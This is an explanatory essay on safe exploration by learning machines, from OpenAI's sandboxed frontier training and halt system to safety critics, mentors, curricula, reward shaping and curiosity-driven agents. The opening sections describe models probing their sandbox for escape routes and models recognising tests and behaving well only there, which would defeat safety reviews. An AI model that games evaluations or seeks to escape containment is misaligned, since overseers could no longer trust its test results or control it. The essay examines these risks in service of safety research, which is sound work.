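OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, as it described on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The models browse a stored copy of the web instead. Several independent barriers surround them, so a model that gets through one should still meet another.

OpenAI also set teams of its strongest models to look for ways out of the sandbox. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* that the models found real flaws, some in open-source software that other organisations also use, and that OpenAI sent fixes to the software's developers. The models found no easy escape that the monitors would have missed. But OpenAI expects future models to find flaws it doesn't yet know about, and some outside connections remain because engineers need them to run and watch the tests.

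In November, OpenAI described a central system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The system does not depend on each researcher writing a stop function, and if it fails, the models stop too. Thirty-five seconds is a great improvement on two and a half hours, but agents can still take many actions in that time. OpenAI has run as many as 10,000 agents together on a single mathematical problem. If each acted once every five seconds, they would take 70,000 actions before the halt took effect.

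The same document, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, divides a model's development into three stages of increasing exposure. During research, the model stays in a sandbox. Employees then use it for real work, where it has access to the internet and the company's messages and source code. Finally, the public can use it. The model must pass a safety review each time it moves to the next stage.

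With each stage, safety depends less on barriers and more on the model's own behaviour. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not think that current methods of *alignment* (training a model to act as its developers intend) can prevent harm alone. Once employees are using the model outside the sandbox, OpenAI has to rely more on alignment, and much of its evidence that the model is aligned comes from tests. A meerkat helper also relies on what a pup has learned when it gives the pup its first intact scorpion, but the helper is still there to take the scorpion back.

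### Tests that a model can recognise

A capable model may detect that it is in a test and act differently there. The signs might be implausible customer names, for example, or a task that looks too neat. A model that behaves well only when it detects signs of a test could pass every safety review and then cause harm in real use.

Test results can mislead even when a model recognises only some of the tests. Suppose a model does something harmful in 1% of real tasks. It recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those, but treats the other 10% as real. In 1,000 tests it will do something harmful about once, so its apparent risk will be 0.1%, a tenth of the true figure. If it learns to recognise every test, testers will see no harm however many tests they run. The 3/*n* rule fails here because it assumes that the risk is the same in tests as in real tasks.

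Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) measured this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* by asking models to judge whether records of conversations and tasks came from tests or real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People scored 0.92. Models have become far more capable since then.

A model that recognises a test may behave the same way outside it, or it may not, and good behaviour in the test is consistent with either possibility. Careful behaviour can also fail to carry over without any intent to deceive. If a model has been rewarded for being careful only in sandboxes, it may have learned to be careful only in places that look like sandboxes. This resembles the juvenile predator whose policy was right only under protection, except that the juvenile could not tell that its surroundings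 were unusually safe.

### Growing up in a simulated world

If models behave differently when they recognise a test, one answer is to raise them in a simulated world without their knowing it is simulated. Jacob Cannell proposes this in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022). A *simbox* is a closed simulated world in which artificial agents would grow up, learn, cooperate and compete. They would probably lack even the concepts needed to suspect that they were in a simulation. Researchers would try out different designs in many such worlds and keep those whose agents came to care about others.

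In Cannell's plan, information would generally flow only out of the simulation. Human judges would watch the agents and inspect their thoughts, but the agents would never receive the judges' scores as rewards, so they could not learn to please the judges. Researchers would have to test each agent many times as it developed, because Cannell expects its alignment to vary over that period. He points out that even the most altruistic adults may once have been selfish children.

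The final test is a decision that would be fatal outside the simulation. One agent gains enormous magical power and must choose between ruling the world for ever at the others' expense and giving up its own life to bring them back and empower them. Researchers could also take the other agents out of several finished worlds and ask which world they would prefer to live in. Their answers would help show how well each winner had treated the others.

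Cannell argues that testing dangerous technology in simulation is ordinary engineering, and mentions cars and nuclear weapons. But engineers could check their simulations of both against real tests. The United States ran more than a thousand nuclear tests before it stopped, and the results helped correct the simulations that replaced testing. Nobody can check a simbox against records of what a superhuman AI did after its release, because a bad first release might leave no chance to correct the simulation.

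The main objection to a simbox is that its agents would have to be kept from knowing about computers, simulations and AI safety tests. Current language models are poor candidates because they learn a great deal about all three from human writing. Agents raised without any of that knowledge might be easier to deceive, but they would be less like the systems people want to use. To do useful work in the real world, they would have to learn that their old world was a simulation, that its magic was not real, and that people had been watching them.

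Nobody could be sure that an agent would stay generous after discovering that its world was a test. Researchers could try to find out by letting it "escape" into a second simulation that looked like the real world, but the agent would have good reason to suspect that this one was a test too.

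## Machines that explore the real world within limits

Even a machine that engineers have trained well in a simulator may have things to learn in the real world, where some mistakes are fatal. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, by Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Marcus Hutter, proves that, for one natural standard of success, no learner, however clever, can safely search for the best way to behave there.

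### An agent that has to try everything

The standard is *asymptotic optimality*. An agent meets it if, in every possible environment, its prospects eventually become as good as they could be from wherever it then is. The possible environments include every one whose probabilities a computer could calculate, even those with traps or rules that change over time. Because the standard compares an agent's prospects only with what is still possible, it is lenient in this respect, and even the learner trapped in Hell in the earlier example would meet it.

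The theorem needs one assumption about the agent's actual environment. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and Cohen, Catt and Hutter assume that no course of action brings rewards close to 1 for ever. They call this the No Heaven assumption.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an agent pulls a red lever ten times and then never again, though it keeps passing the lever. A second environment could match the real one exactly until the eleventh pull, after which every reward is 1, the maximum, for ever. The agent never makes that pull, so it sees the same things and behaves the same way in both environments. In the second, it keeps missing the maximum reward when it is only one pull away, so it is not asymptotically optimal. The same argument works for any number of pulls, and for any longer course of action that a computer program could specify. An asymptotically optimal agent therefore has to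 keep trying everything it keeps having the chance to try.

Some of the things an exploring agent might try are dangerous. If a course of action carries at least some fixed risk of destroying the agent each time, an agent that keeps repeating it is certain to be destroyed eventually. The agent can avoid destruction only if it runs out of opportunities to destroy itself. Cohen, Catt and Hutter call an agent with no such opportunities left "incapacitated", because an agent with much power to act in a world like ours could nearly always find some way to destroy itself.

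Agents built to a lower standard can survive. An agent that weighs each experiment by its likely benefit may decide to stop exploring. In an example from the same paper, one action always gives half a point. Another either never gives anything, or gives nothing until some unknown time and a full point from then on. If the agent tries the second action at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes 99% sure that this action will never earn a point, and calculates that it should not try again. It may be wrong and miss out for ever. One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and it bothered him that he could never find out.

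### Matching a mentor

Cohen, Catt and Hutter propose the more modest goal of doing at least as well as a mentor. Their agent, Mentee, never experiments on its own. At each step it estimates how much it would learn about the world and the mentor's habits if the mentor took over for a while. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. When it keeps control, it takes the action that looks best given its current beliefs.

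They prove that Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor in the long run, and that its probability of handing over control falls towards zero. Mentee starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn. If it kept handing over control whenever it expected to learn a fixed amount, it would eventually learn more than there was to know.

They tested an approximate version on a grid of 100 squares, where each square had a one-in-five chance of being a trap that gave a large penalty forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on 6.7% of steps.

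Mentee is safe only when it explores. At other times, it can still destroy itself by wrongly predicting that an untried action is good. It also needs a mentor who knows what to avoid, and a human mentor's time is expensive. In 2025, Plaut and colleagues proved a related result for agents that can also apply what they learn to similar situations. Even when some mistakes cannot be undone, such an agent's average shortfall in reward and the share of steps on which it asks for help both shrink towards zero.

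### Going only where return is possible

An older approach, proposed by Moldovan and Abbeel in 2012, needs no mentor. The machine explores only where it can probably get back. It may follow a plan only if it would have at least a required chance, δ, of returning to its home state when its operators recalled it. Novice pilots of model helicopters do something similar when they fly low enough to switch off at any time and still land safely.

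The explorer must also know which way to go. Suppose one of two paths leads home and the other ends in a pit, but the explorer can't tell them apart. A way back certainly exists, but the explorer has only a 50% chance of choosing it.

Even deciding whether a safe plan exists is NP-hard, so in practice the computing time can grow enormously with the size of the map. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly. Any plan that meets the condition is safe enough, but the explorer sometimes avoids a move it could have made safely.

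The method was tested on a simulated rover exploring two square kilometres of Martian terrain, modelled from real height data. The rover could go down steep slopes but climb only gentle ones, so it could easily get stuck in a crater. The table shows how much the rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain in 15,000 steps.

| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty (higher is better) |
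|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

The rover with no limit learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. So a limit can help a machine learn more by keeping it able to move. Of the three limits, the loosest allowed the most learning, but it also allowed a 30% chance of stranding the rover, which few people would accept if they had only one.

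*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) describes how a machine can gradually widen the region known to be safe. The machine starts from a few places known to be safe and uses measurements there to judge the places nearby. Suppose a rover can manage slopes of up to 30 degrees, measures a slope of 10 degrees where it stands, and is on ground where the slope changes by at most 2 degrees per metre. Everything within ten metres must then be safe, so the rover can drive to the edge of that circle, measure again and extend the region. The method replaces the fixed rate of change with a statistical model that gives each estimate a margin of error. It also requires the machine to have a way back.

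This works only if neighbouring situations are about equally dangerous. Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues (2020) object in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* that this isn't true of driving, where a slight turn of the wheel can mean hitting another car instead of passing it.

### A limit on the average cost

Instead of mapping safe places, engineers can limit how often a policy fails. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, state the aim in a standard form:

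maximise V_R(π) subject to V_C(π) ≤ χ

V_R(π) and V_C(π) are the average total reward and average total cost per episode under policy π. If a failure has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, and everything else has a cost of 0, V_C(π) is the probability of failure. The limit χ is then the highest probability of failure the engineers will accept.

A common way to solve this is to maximise

V_R(π) − λ × (V_C(π) − χ)

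where λ is a penalty for failure. The algorithm raises λ while the policy fails too often and lowers it when the policy fails less often than the limit allows. Many methods of this kind produce a policy that meets the limit at the end of training, but exceed it along the way. They are then useful in a simulator but offer little protection to a machine learning in the real world.

A limit can keep a machine from the best route even when the machine always obeys it. In this invented example, a robot carries parcels across a warehouse. The three squares marked "Edge" run beside an open stairwell, and shelves block the squares below them.

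| Start | Edge | Edge | Edge | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | Shelf | Shelf | Shelf | Floor |
| Floor | Floor | Floor | Floor | Floor |

A delivery earns 20 points, and each move costs 1 point. On each edge square, the robot has a 0.5% chance of falling down the stairwell, and a trip that ends in a fall scores −100. The direct route takes 4 moves and the detour takes 8.

| Route | Score if the parcel arrives | Chance of a fall | Average score |
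|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 16 | 1.5% | 14.3 |
| Detour | 12 | 0 | 12.0 |

The direct route scores better on average. But if the engineers allow at most a 1% chance of a fall on any trip, the robot has to take the detour, which scores about 2.3 points less per trip. Whether the limit is a mistake depends on whether −100 is the right score for a fall. If the penalty were more than about 250 points, perhaps because people use the stairs, the detour would be better even without a limit.

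If the limit applies instead to the average over many trips, the robot can take the direct route on two-thirds of its trips and the detour on the rest. Its average chance of a fall is then 1%, which meets the limit, and its average score rises to about 13.5. But each trip along the edge is as dangerous as before, so a limit on the average is not enough for engineers who want to protect people on the stairs on every trip.

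### Critics that veto dangerous actions

The warehouse robot was given the risk of each square, but a real learner has to estimate it. A *safety critic* is a learned function that estimates how likely an action is to lead to failure, either at once or later. The robot's policy proposes an action, and the robot carries it out only if the critic's estimate is low enough.

An ordinary critic can badly underestimate the danger of actions that are rare in its training data. Bharadhwaj and colleagues train theirs to be pessimistic by raising its danger estimates for actions that the current policy favours and lowering them for actions in the recorded data. If the estimate for a proposed action is too high, the policy proposes another, up to a hundred times. If none passes, the robot takes the one with the lowest estimate.

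In five simulated tasks, such as pushing an upright block without toppling it, this reduced failure rates by up to 50% compared with earlier methods, with similar or better rewards. But the robots failed quite often early in training, even when the engineers set the permitted probability of failure to zero. The critic learned to recognise failure from examples of the robot failing, so it was least reliable at the start. The failure rate dropped below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes, which is too late if the first failure destroys the robot.

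An overestimate of risk can also persist because it keeps the robot from collecting the data that would correct it. Suppose the warehouse engineers relax the limit to 2% per trip, so that the direct route, with an actual risk of 1.5%, is acceptable. The critic has little data from the stairwell and estimates the risk at 2% per edge square, or about 6% for the route. It therefore blocks the route, and the robot never goes there. The adults who avoided all black blocks in Gopnik's experiment likewise got no evidence that could correct their belief.

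Letting the robot gather the evidence itself would not help much. By the 3/*n* rule, it would need about 450 steps along the edge without a fall to show that the route meets the 2% limit. With a true risk of 0.5% per step, it would have only about a 10% chance of surviving those steps. The engineers would do better to measure how slippery the floor is or put up a temporary railing.

### What critics achieve on real robots

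Recent systems reduce the early danger by giving the critic examples of failure before the robot starts to explore. In *Failure-Aware RL*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) did this with a robot arm that had learned its tasks from demonstrations and was improving by trial and error. They recorded successes and failures, and trained a model to predict whether the next few steps would lead to a failure that a person would have to put right, such as a broken glass. They also trained a *recovery policy* on recordings of people steering the arm out of trouble. This policy took control whenever the model predicted too high a risk of failure.

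On a real arm, in tasks such as pushing fragile objects without hitting a wall, this reduced such failures by an average of 73.1% and raised the arm's performance by 11.3%. Li and colleagues explain the better performance by assuming that safe actions generally bring more reward than risky ones, so each correction also steers the policy towards better behaviour. That assumption is plausible when the risky action is knocking over a glass, but it is false in the warehouse example, where the riskier route earns more and the same kind of correction would lower the robot's score.

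A model trained on examples of failure can still be wrong about situations unlike any of them. In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) therefore use a critic that estimates both the danger and how much evidence supports that estimate. The recovery policy takes over if the danger is too high or there is too little evidence. They tested the method in two simulated tasks and on a real arm learning to insert a USB plug, where an awkward push can damage the plug or the socket. Across these tests, it had between 13.4% and 57.1% fewer unsafe events than earlier methods that also used recovery policies.

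SEVI also had the highest final success rate of the methods compared in these tests, even though vetoing unfamiliar actions could make a robot explore too little to learn. This may depend on the task, since there are few useful ways to insert a USB plug and demonstrations can cover most of them. A robot that had to find an entirely new way of doing something would have many more of its actions vetoed.

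Shithil and Liu say that their method cannot guarantee zero violations. The other methods cannot guarantee this either. A 73% reduction in failures still leaves 27 of every 100, which a laboratory with spare glasses can accept but a hospital could not.

A robot can also learn the wrong lesson from being rescued. When a recovery policy saves a stumbling robot, the rewards that follow come partly from the recovery policy's actions. A learner that credits all of the reward to its own actions may learn that stumbling is harmless, just as a juvenile predator protected from injury learns that a failed attack hardly matters. *SafeExplorer* (2026) describes an algorithm that removes the recovery policy's contribution when calculating how to update the learner's policy. The algorithm is meant to keep the number of falls low enough for training on real robots, but so far the experiments are simulated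 and use far more practice than a real robot could get.

### Undoing mistakes and asking for help

Some mistakes are harmless if someone can undo them. In ordinary training, a person puts everything back at the start of each episode. In 2017, Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues proposed Leave No Trace, a method in which the robot also learns to put everything back itself. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) describes the method as training one policy to do the task and another to return to the starting position, and asking for a person only when the return fails. Bharadhwaj and colleagues write that the return policy also takes over when the robot gets into an unsafe state. The robot also learns which places to avoid, because it regularly fails to get back from them.

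A robot may fail to return to its starting state only because it hasn't yet learned how, and then it asks for help it doesn't need. Xie and colleagues instead train a classifier to recognise states from which the robot cannot recover, such as when it has dropped an object off the table. Whenever the robot enters such a state, their method, PAINT, gives it a lower reward than the task ever can, so it learns to avoid those states. If the classifier classes the robot as stuck, the robot asks a person to reset it.

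The person also has to tell the classifier which states were irreversible, but needs to check only a few. Once a robot is stuck, it stays stuck, so every state before the fatal mistake is reversible and every state after it is not. The person can look at the middle of the recording, decide which half contains the mistake, and repeat with that half. Finding the mistake in a recording of 500 steps takes about nine checks. In a simulated maze, the person had to label about 3,260 states, whereas earlier methods required labels for all 200,000.

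In two other simulated tasks, the robot requested 80 resets while learning to move a mug and 124 while learning to insert a peg, far fewer than with earlier methods that let the robot choose when to request one. Requests became rarer over about three million steps of training.

A robot using PAINT asks for help after it gets stuck, although this happens less often as it learns to avoid such states. Asking afterwards is good enough when a mug has fallen on the floor, because a person can pick it up, but it would not help a helicopter that had crashed. The classifier can also be too cautious. In the maze, it eventually classified nearly everything away from the path to the goal as irreversible, including places from which the robot could have returned. This sped up learning because nothing useful lay there, but if the goal later moved, the robot would have no reason to look for it outside the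 path.

By October 2026, an agent controlling real robots could ask for more specific help. *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026) describes an agent that writes programs for robots to run and sends requests to a human operator. For example, it asked the operator to put a fryer in positions it had worked out from its own measurements.

The agent also turns each mishap into a rule for its later programs. After one robot turned on the spot and swung its base into a cabinet, the agent checked the area that the base would sweep in every later movement. Another robot's elbow hit a camera, so the agent kept the arm away from the cameras and avoided unusual postures. Learning a general rule from one accident is much faster than adjusting estimates over hundreds of failures, and it leaves far fewer chances for a worse accident. But the agent still needs the first accident, which did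 little harm in these cases. A rule about cabinets will not stop the robot from backing into a person unless the agent sees what the two cases have in common.

### Teachers that step in and then withdraw

Of these methods, artificial teachers come closest to what parents do. Cohen, Catt and Hutter suggest that the field may need more theory about "parenting" artificial agents. They point out that parents try to arrange a child's surroundings so that the child could break an arm but not their neck.

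Turchetta and colleagues had put part of this idea into practice by 2020. They compare their method to teaching a child to ride a bicycle, first with training wheels, then with an adult running alongside, and finally with only knee and elbow pads. A teacher program has a fixed set of *interventions*, each specifying which states are too dangerous for the student and where to move it if it enters one. The teacher does not need to know how to do the task, just as a parent who cannot ride a bicycle can still catch a falling child.

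The student gains nothing from being rescued, and each rescue counts against a limit. Without the teacher, a student can fail only where the teacher used to rescue it or where the teacher could not have saved it. So if the permitted rates of rescues and of failures under the teacher add up to no more than the permitted rate of failures without the teacher, a policy that meets the teacher's limits will also be safe enough without the teacher. A student therefore cannot pass by relying on rescue. The juvenile predator in Rajendra and Gokhale's model was not tested in this way.

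The teacher also learns, by guiding one student through a series of interventions, observing how well that student finally does, and trying a better series on the next student. It moves a student to the next stage when the student earns enough reward and needs few enough rescues. Meerkat helpers, by contrast, judge a pup's stage mainly by the sound of its begging calls.

One test was a simulated frozen lake, where the student had to cross a slippery grid without falling in. When a student was in danger, a gentle intervention returned it to its previous position, while a strict one sent it back to the start. Students that always received the gentle intervention learned quickly but stopped improving, because they could recover from mistakes in a way that would be impossible without the teacher. Students that always received the strict intervention explored too little to reach the goal. The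 best teacher began with the gentle intervention and later switched to the strict one.

This comes close to testing Rajendra and Gokhale's argument for gradual exposure. Under constant protection, the students progressed quickly and then stalled, and they improved again when the consequences became more realistic. The students were algorithms learning on a small grid, so the result is weak evidence about real cubs, but it shows that gradual exposure can work in practice.

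In a second test, students learned to land a simulated spacecraft on a flat pad surrounded by rough ground. The "narrow" intervention made the pad easier to find but kept students from experiencing much of what could happen. The "wide" intervention was more like the real task but harder to learn under. Each row shows the average for ten students.

| Teacher | Failures during training | Successful landings afterwards |
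|---|---|---|
| None | 1,228.8 | 90.1% |
| Narrow only | 1.0 | 72.4% |
| Wide only | 3.4 | 81.4% |
| Narrow, then wide | 1.6 | 88.4% |

The staged teacher prevented nearly all failures during training, and its students performed almost as well as those that learned alone. The same series of interventions also worked for students with noisy sensors, so engineers may not have to train a new teacher for every robot.

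After training, the taught students failed on 10.5% of their landings, compared with 7.9% for the untaught ones. The difference may be due to chance, because among students with noisy sensors the taught ones failed slightly less often. If it is real, it would take about 47,000 landings for the extra failures to exceed the 1,227 avoided in training. Either way, a spacecraft that crashes on one landing in ten is too dangerous to carry people, so a teacher can make training safe and still produce a student that isn't safe enough to use.

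The method also assumes that somebody can build reliable rescues. That is realistic for a system that stops an aircraft from stalling, but no teacher can put a car back where it was a second before a collision. Training the teacher also takes many students, 30 for the frozen lake. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) avoids this training by replacing the teacher with a safety budget that changes during learning according to rules of thumb.

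The recovery policies in the 2026 experiments with robot arms apply the same standard throughout training, and return control to the learner as soon as its proposed actions look safe. This is simpler than designing a series of training stages, but it does not show how the robot will behave without the recovery policy, which matters if engineers plan to remove it.

### Rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

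A teacher can also help by giving extra rewards for progress. Skinner shaped pigeons' behaviour this way, and engineers use *reward shaping* when a learner would otherwise succeed too rarely to learn. But careless rewards can teach the wrong behaviour. Suppose engineers give the warehouse robot three extra points for each step towards the goal but don't deduct them for steps back. Each time the robot steps forward and back again, it gains one point after the penalties for both moves, so it can earn more by pacing back and forth than by delivering the parcel.

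Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell solved this problem in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). The engineer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its *potential*, which expresses how promising the state is. When the learner moves from state *s* to state *s′*, it receives its normal reward plus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 1 and the potential is higher nearer the goal, a step back costs exactly as much as the step forward earned, so pacing to and fro earns nothing extra.

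The best policy stays the same because the extra rewards cancel out. Over three steps, with γ still equal to 1, they add up to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

If every final state has a potential of 0, the extra rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), whatever the learner does. They therefore change the value of every policy by the same amount, so the ranking of the policies stays the same. This also holds when γ is less than 1. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that no other extra reward based only on the action and the states before and after it can guarantee an unchanged ranking in every environment.

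Protection carries no such guarantee, as the small predator example shows. An adult with 2 units of energy had an 81% chance of success if it took safe prey and 54% if it attacked dangerous prey. Suppose an engineer gives a potential of 0.5 to having 2 units, 0.8 to having 3, and 0 to success and death. Both values then fall by 0.5, from 0.81 to 0.31 for safe prey and from 0.54 to 0.04 for attacking, so safe prey is still the better choice. But full protection from injury raised the chance of success from attacking to 84% and left safe prey at 81%, so attacking became the better choice.

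Protection changes what happens after an action, while potential-based shaping only adds rewards that cancel out, so engineers can leave those rewards in place permanently.

Like Skinner's method, potential-based shaping does not make mistakes less harmful, though sensible potentials can reduce their number by helping the learner find a good policy sooner. The guarantee covers which policy is best, not what the learner tries while learning.

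## Machines that play without a set task

A warehouse robot's rewards, including any extra ones for progress, all serve the task of delivering a parcel. A kitten batting a ball has no comparable task. Engineers can get a machine to act without one by using an *intrinsic reward*, which depends on what the machine experiences or learns rather than on what it achieves.

### Rewards for exploring

The simplest intrinsic reward is for novelty. The machine counts how often it has been in each state and gets less reward each time it returns. Another is for prediction error. The machine predicts what will follow its action and gets more reward the more wrong its prediction is. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents with only the prediction-error reward in 54 simulated environments, most of them Atari video games. In 75% of the Atari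 games, one version of the agents scored higher than an agent acting at random, even though the game score was never part of their reward.

Both rewards can fail when the environment contains pure noise, such as a television showing static. Every picture is new and unpredictable, so the machine can earn rewards for ever by watching. Other kinds of randomness can cause the same problem. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent in the game Montezuma's Revenge that went back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the agent's last action at random, so the agent could never predict whether its next step would take it through the doorway.

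A reward for *learning progress* avoids this by paying for improvement in the machine's predictions. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, use a version that is roughly

reward = log(error before the latest update) − log(error now)

where the first term is an average that a second network estimates. Suppose the machine is learning what a lever does, and an update halves its error from 0.8 to 0.4. The reward is log 2, or about 0.69. If its error in predicting static is 0.8 both before and after the update, the reward is log 1, which is 0.

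| Reward for | A lever that always does the same thing | A screen of random static |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Falls with each visit | Stays high, because every picture is new |
| Prediction error | Falls as predictions improve | Stays high |
| Learning progress | Positive until the machine has learned what the lever does | About zero on average |

Hou and colleagues tested several exploration methods in a simulated car that has to build up speed to climb out of a valley. A noisy version added an action that replaced what the agent saw with random numbers. The agent rewarded for learning progress reached 76.5% of the possible situations without noise and 67.0% with it. One agent rewarded for prediction error did better without noise, at 90.9%, but reached only 12.8% with it. Learning progress therefore suits a noisy world, though it is not always the fastest way to explore a predictable one.

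### Why curiosity is not enough for safety

Dangerous places are often unfamiliar, hard to predict and full of things to learn, so all three rewards can attract a machine to them. In the study of 54 environments, the agents received no signal that a game had ended, so death was just another event, "to be avoided only if it is boring". They still mostly learned to stay alive, because dying sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict. A real robot cannot learn to avoid damage this way, because it would have to break many times.

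In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent with a different novelty reward learned to collect the points it could reliably get, then kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull and stepping between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that these situations stayed interesting because they were hard to reach, so the agent rarely experienced them. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) therefore warns that curiosity-driven exploration "can't ensure safety", although it helps a learner.

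Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, measured how dangerous exploration was in a grid world with slippery ice and deadly lava. An agent rewarded for gaining information discovered the most, but it kept trying to predict where it would slide on the ice and often slid into the lava. An agent rewarded for control over what happened next never died, but it never left its starting place. Combining the two rewards produced more discoveries per death than seeking information alone, but the agent still had to try the ice before it could learn to avoid it.

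### Learning from recordings of human play

Engineers can train a robot to copy people at play, rather than reward it for exploring. People already know how to handle an object without breaking it, so recordings of their play include some of the careful handling that a robot rewarded for exploring lacks. *PlayPolicy* (He, Dou and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to teach a robot hand with 22 controlled joints to turn a cube.

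A person wearing a sensor glove first steers the hand for about 15 minutes, turning the cube in different directions with no goal. A network learns to imitate these movements, and the hand then plays by itself for hours while a computer records what each movement does to the cube. A second network learns from these recordings to predict how the cube will move.

The hand receives a goal, such as a particular orientation for the cube, only at this point. The play network generates 1,024 short sequences of movements, and the second network predicts the result of each. The hand carries out the start of the most promising sequence, then the system checks where the cube is and plans again.

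He and colleagues compared this with other methods in 128 simulated trials that each required turning the cube more than 90 degrees. The table shows how often each method brought the cube close to the goal.

| Method | Within about 34 degrees | Within about 23 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Play with no goal | 36.7% | 15.6% |
| Imitation, treating wherever the cube ended up as the goal | 53.9% | 25.8% |
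| Play plus planning (PlayPolicy) | 91.4% | 72.7% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, same amount of practice | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, about 490 times as much practice | 86.7% | 86.7% |

PlayPolicy needed far less practice than reinforcement learning, but reinforcement learning was more precise with enough practice. On a real hand, PlayPolicy came within 34 degrees in 90.0% of trials, compared with 38.3% for play without a goal and 11.4% for random turning at the same speed. He and colleagues call the results on the real hand provisional.

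The variety of the play also mattered. A version of the play network that always responded to the same situation in the same way still reached 88% of the cube's orientations, but it covered only 55% of the transitions between them, compared with 84% for the version that varied its movements. More transitions give the second network more to learn from and the planner more ways to reach a goal.

Nobody had to write safety rules for the hand, because the person's care was part of what it imitated. The results measure how well the hand turned the cube, but not how much damage the imitation prevented, and dropping a cube does little harm anyway. Fifteen minutes of careful play may contain no examples of how to handle a rare emergency, so a robot that could hurt someone would still need other protection.

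### Thirteen agents on an island

The robot hand had people to copy, but in *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) studied what capable agents do when nobody gives them a task, a reward or a demonstration. They used Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code, running the language model Claude Opus 4.7, to control a body on a simulated island. They called this agent Eko and ran thirteen copies separately for thirty hours each.

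The island has platforms of various heights, including a tall column called the Spire, as well as twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Eko receives a written description of where everything is. It can walk, jump, stop, and pick up, place and throw things. It has to find out for itself that throwing the rock hard enough creates new cubes on impact.

Each session began with the word "Begin". Whenever an agent stopped, a program prompted it to continue doing whatever it wanted. Every hour, the program cleared the agent's conversation and restored the island to its original state. Only the agent's files remained, including a diary of what it had done and notes on what it had learned. The language model never changed, so an agent could keep what it learned beyond the hour only if it was in those files.

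The agents spent their time in different ways. Agent 9 spelled its name in cubes and bowled the rock at other cubes set up as pins. Agent 12 laid out a different figure in each of 25 consecutive sessions, including a butterfly and a sailboat. Agent 1 built a monument, surrounded it with eight cubes and tried to hop all the way round without touching the ground. Some agents also rested, answering each request to continue with a single full stop.

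Agent 10 tried juggling and recorded 50 rounds with two blocks in 2.4 seconds. It then noticed that a single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to rise and fall, and worked out that it had been grabbing the blocks again just after releasing them. It corrected its notes, tried again with proper pauses and completed ten real rounds in 30.7 seconds.

### What the agents learned

To test whether this experience helped, Cloos and colleagues gave the thirteen agents four goals and compared them with thirteen agents that had never been on the island. Each agent had an hour for each goal.

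| Goal | Inexperienced agents | Agents with 30 hours of experience |
|---|---|---|
| Build many towers of five blocks | 2 of 13 built more than two | 8 of 13 built more than two |
| Put objects on the Spire | 3.5 on average | 10.3 on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing | More than half failed | 3 of 13 failed |
| Build the tallest tower | Similar heights | Similar heights, but two agents did worse than any beginner |

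If experience made no difference, a gap as large as the one in the first row would arise by chance about 4% of the time. The results on the Spire also suggest that experience helped, so the agents very probably learned something useful.

It is less clear that the agents needed to play to learn it. Like Groos's argument about the tiger, the comparison only sets play against no practice at all. Agents that spent thirty hours on assigned building and throwing exercises might have learned more, or they might have missed discoveries that no exercise called for. Training a third group this way would help settle the question.

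The researchers also tested which notes mattered by erasing every mention of one piece of knowledge from an agent's files, then running the edited and original versions five times on each goal. Without its notes on making cubes with the rock, agent 2 built two towers instead of six, and the original twelve cubes allow only two. Its scores on the other goals did not change. This skill therefore depended on particular notes, but the researchers chose which three agents to edit, and those agents may not be typical.

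### A throw the designers did not know about

The most surprising discovery was that a block flies higher if Eko throws it while jumping. A block thrown straight up from a standing position had reached a height of 19.55 units. Agent 1 predicted about 26 for a throw during a jump, but the block reached 32.24.

Agent 1 guessed that the block was taking on some of its body's upward speed. If so, a block thrown on the way down should not go as high as one thrown from standing. Agent 1 tried this, and the block reached only 16.27. This was a good test because Eko released the block from above its usual standing position, which alone would have made the block go higher than a standing throw.

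The island's code adds 35% of the body's velocity to a thrown object, and six of the thirteen agents discovered this effect and tested it. Cloos and colleagues had not asked for the rule; OpenAI's Codex, another AI coding assistant, included it when writing the code. When the researchers erased the technique from agent 1's files, the agent took 19 minutes to throw a block onto the Spire, up from 60 seconds. But it put more objects there in an hour than before, apparently because it went back to placing them by hand, which was slower but more reliable.

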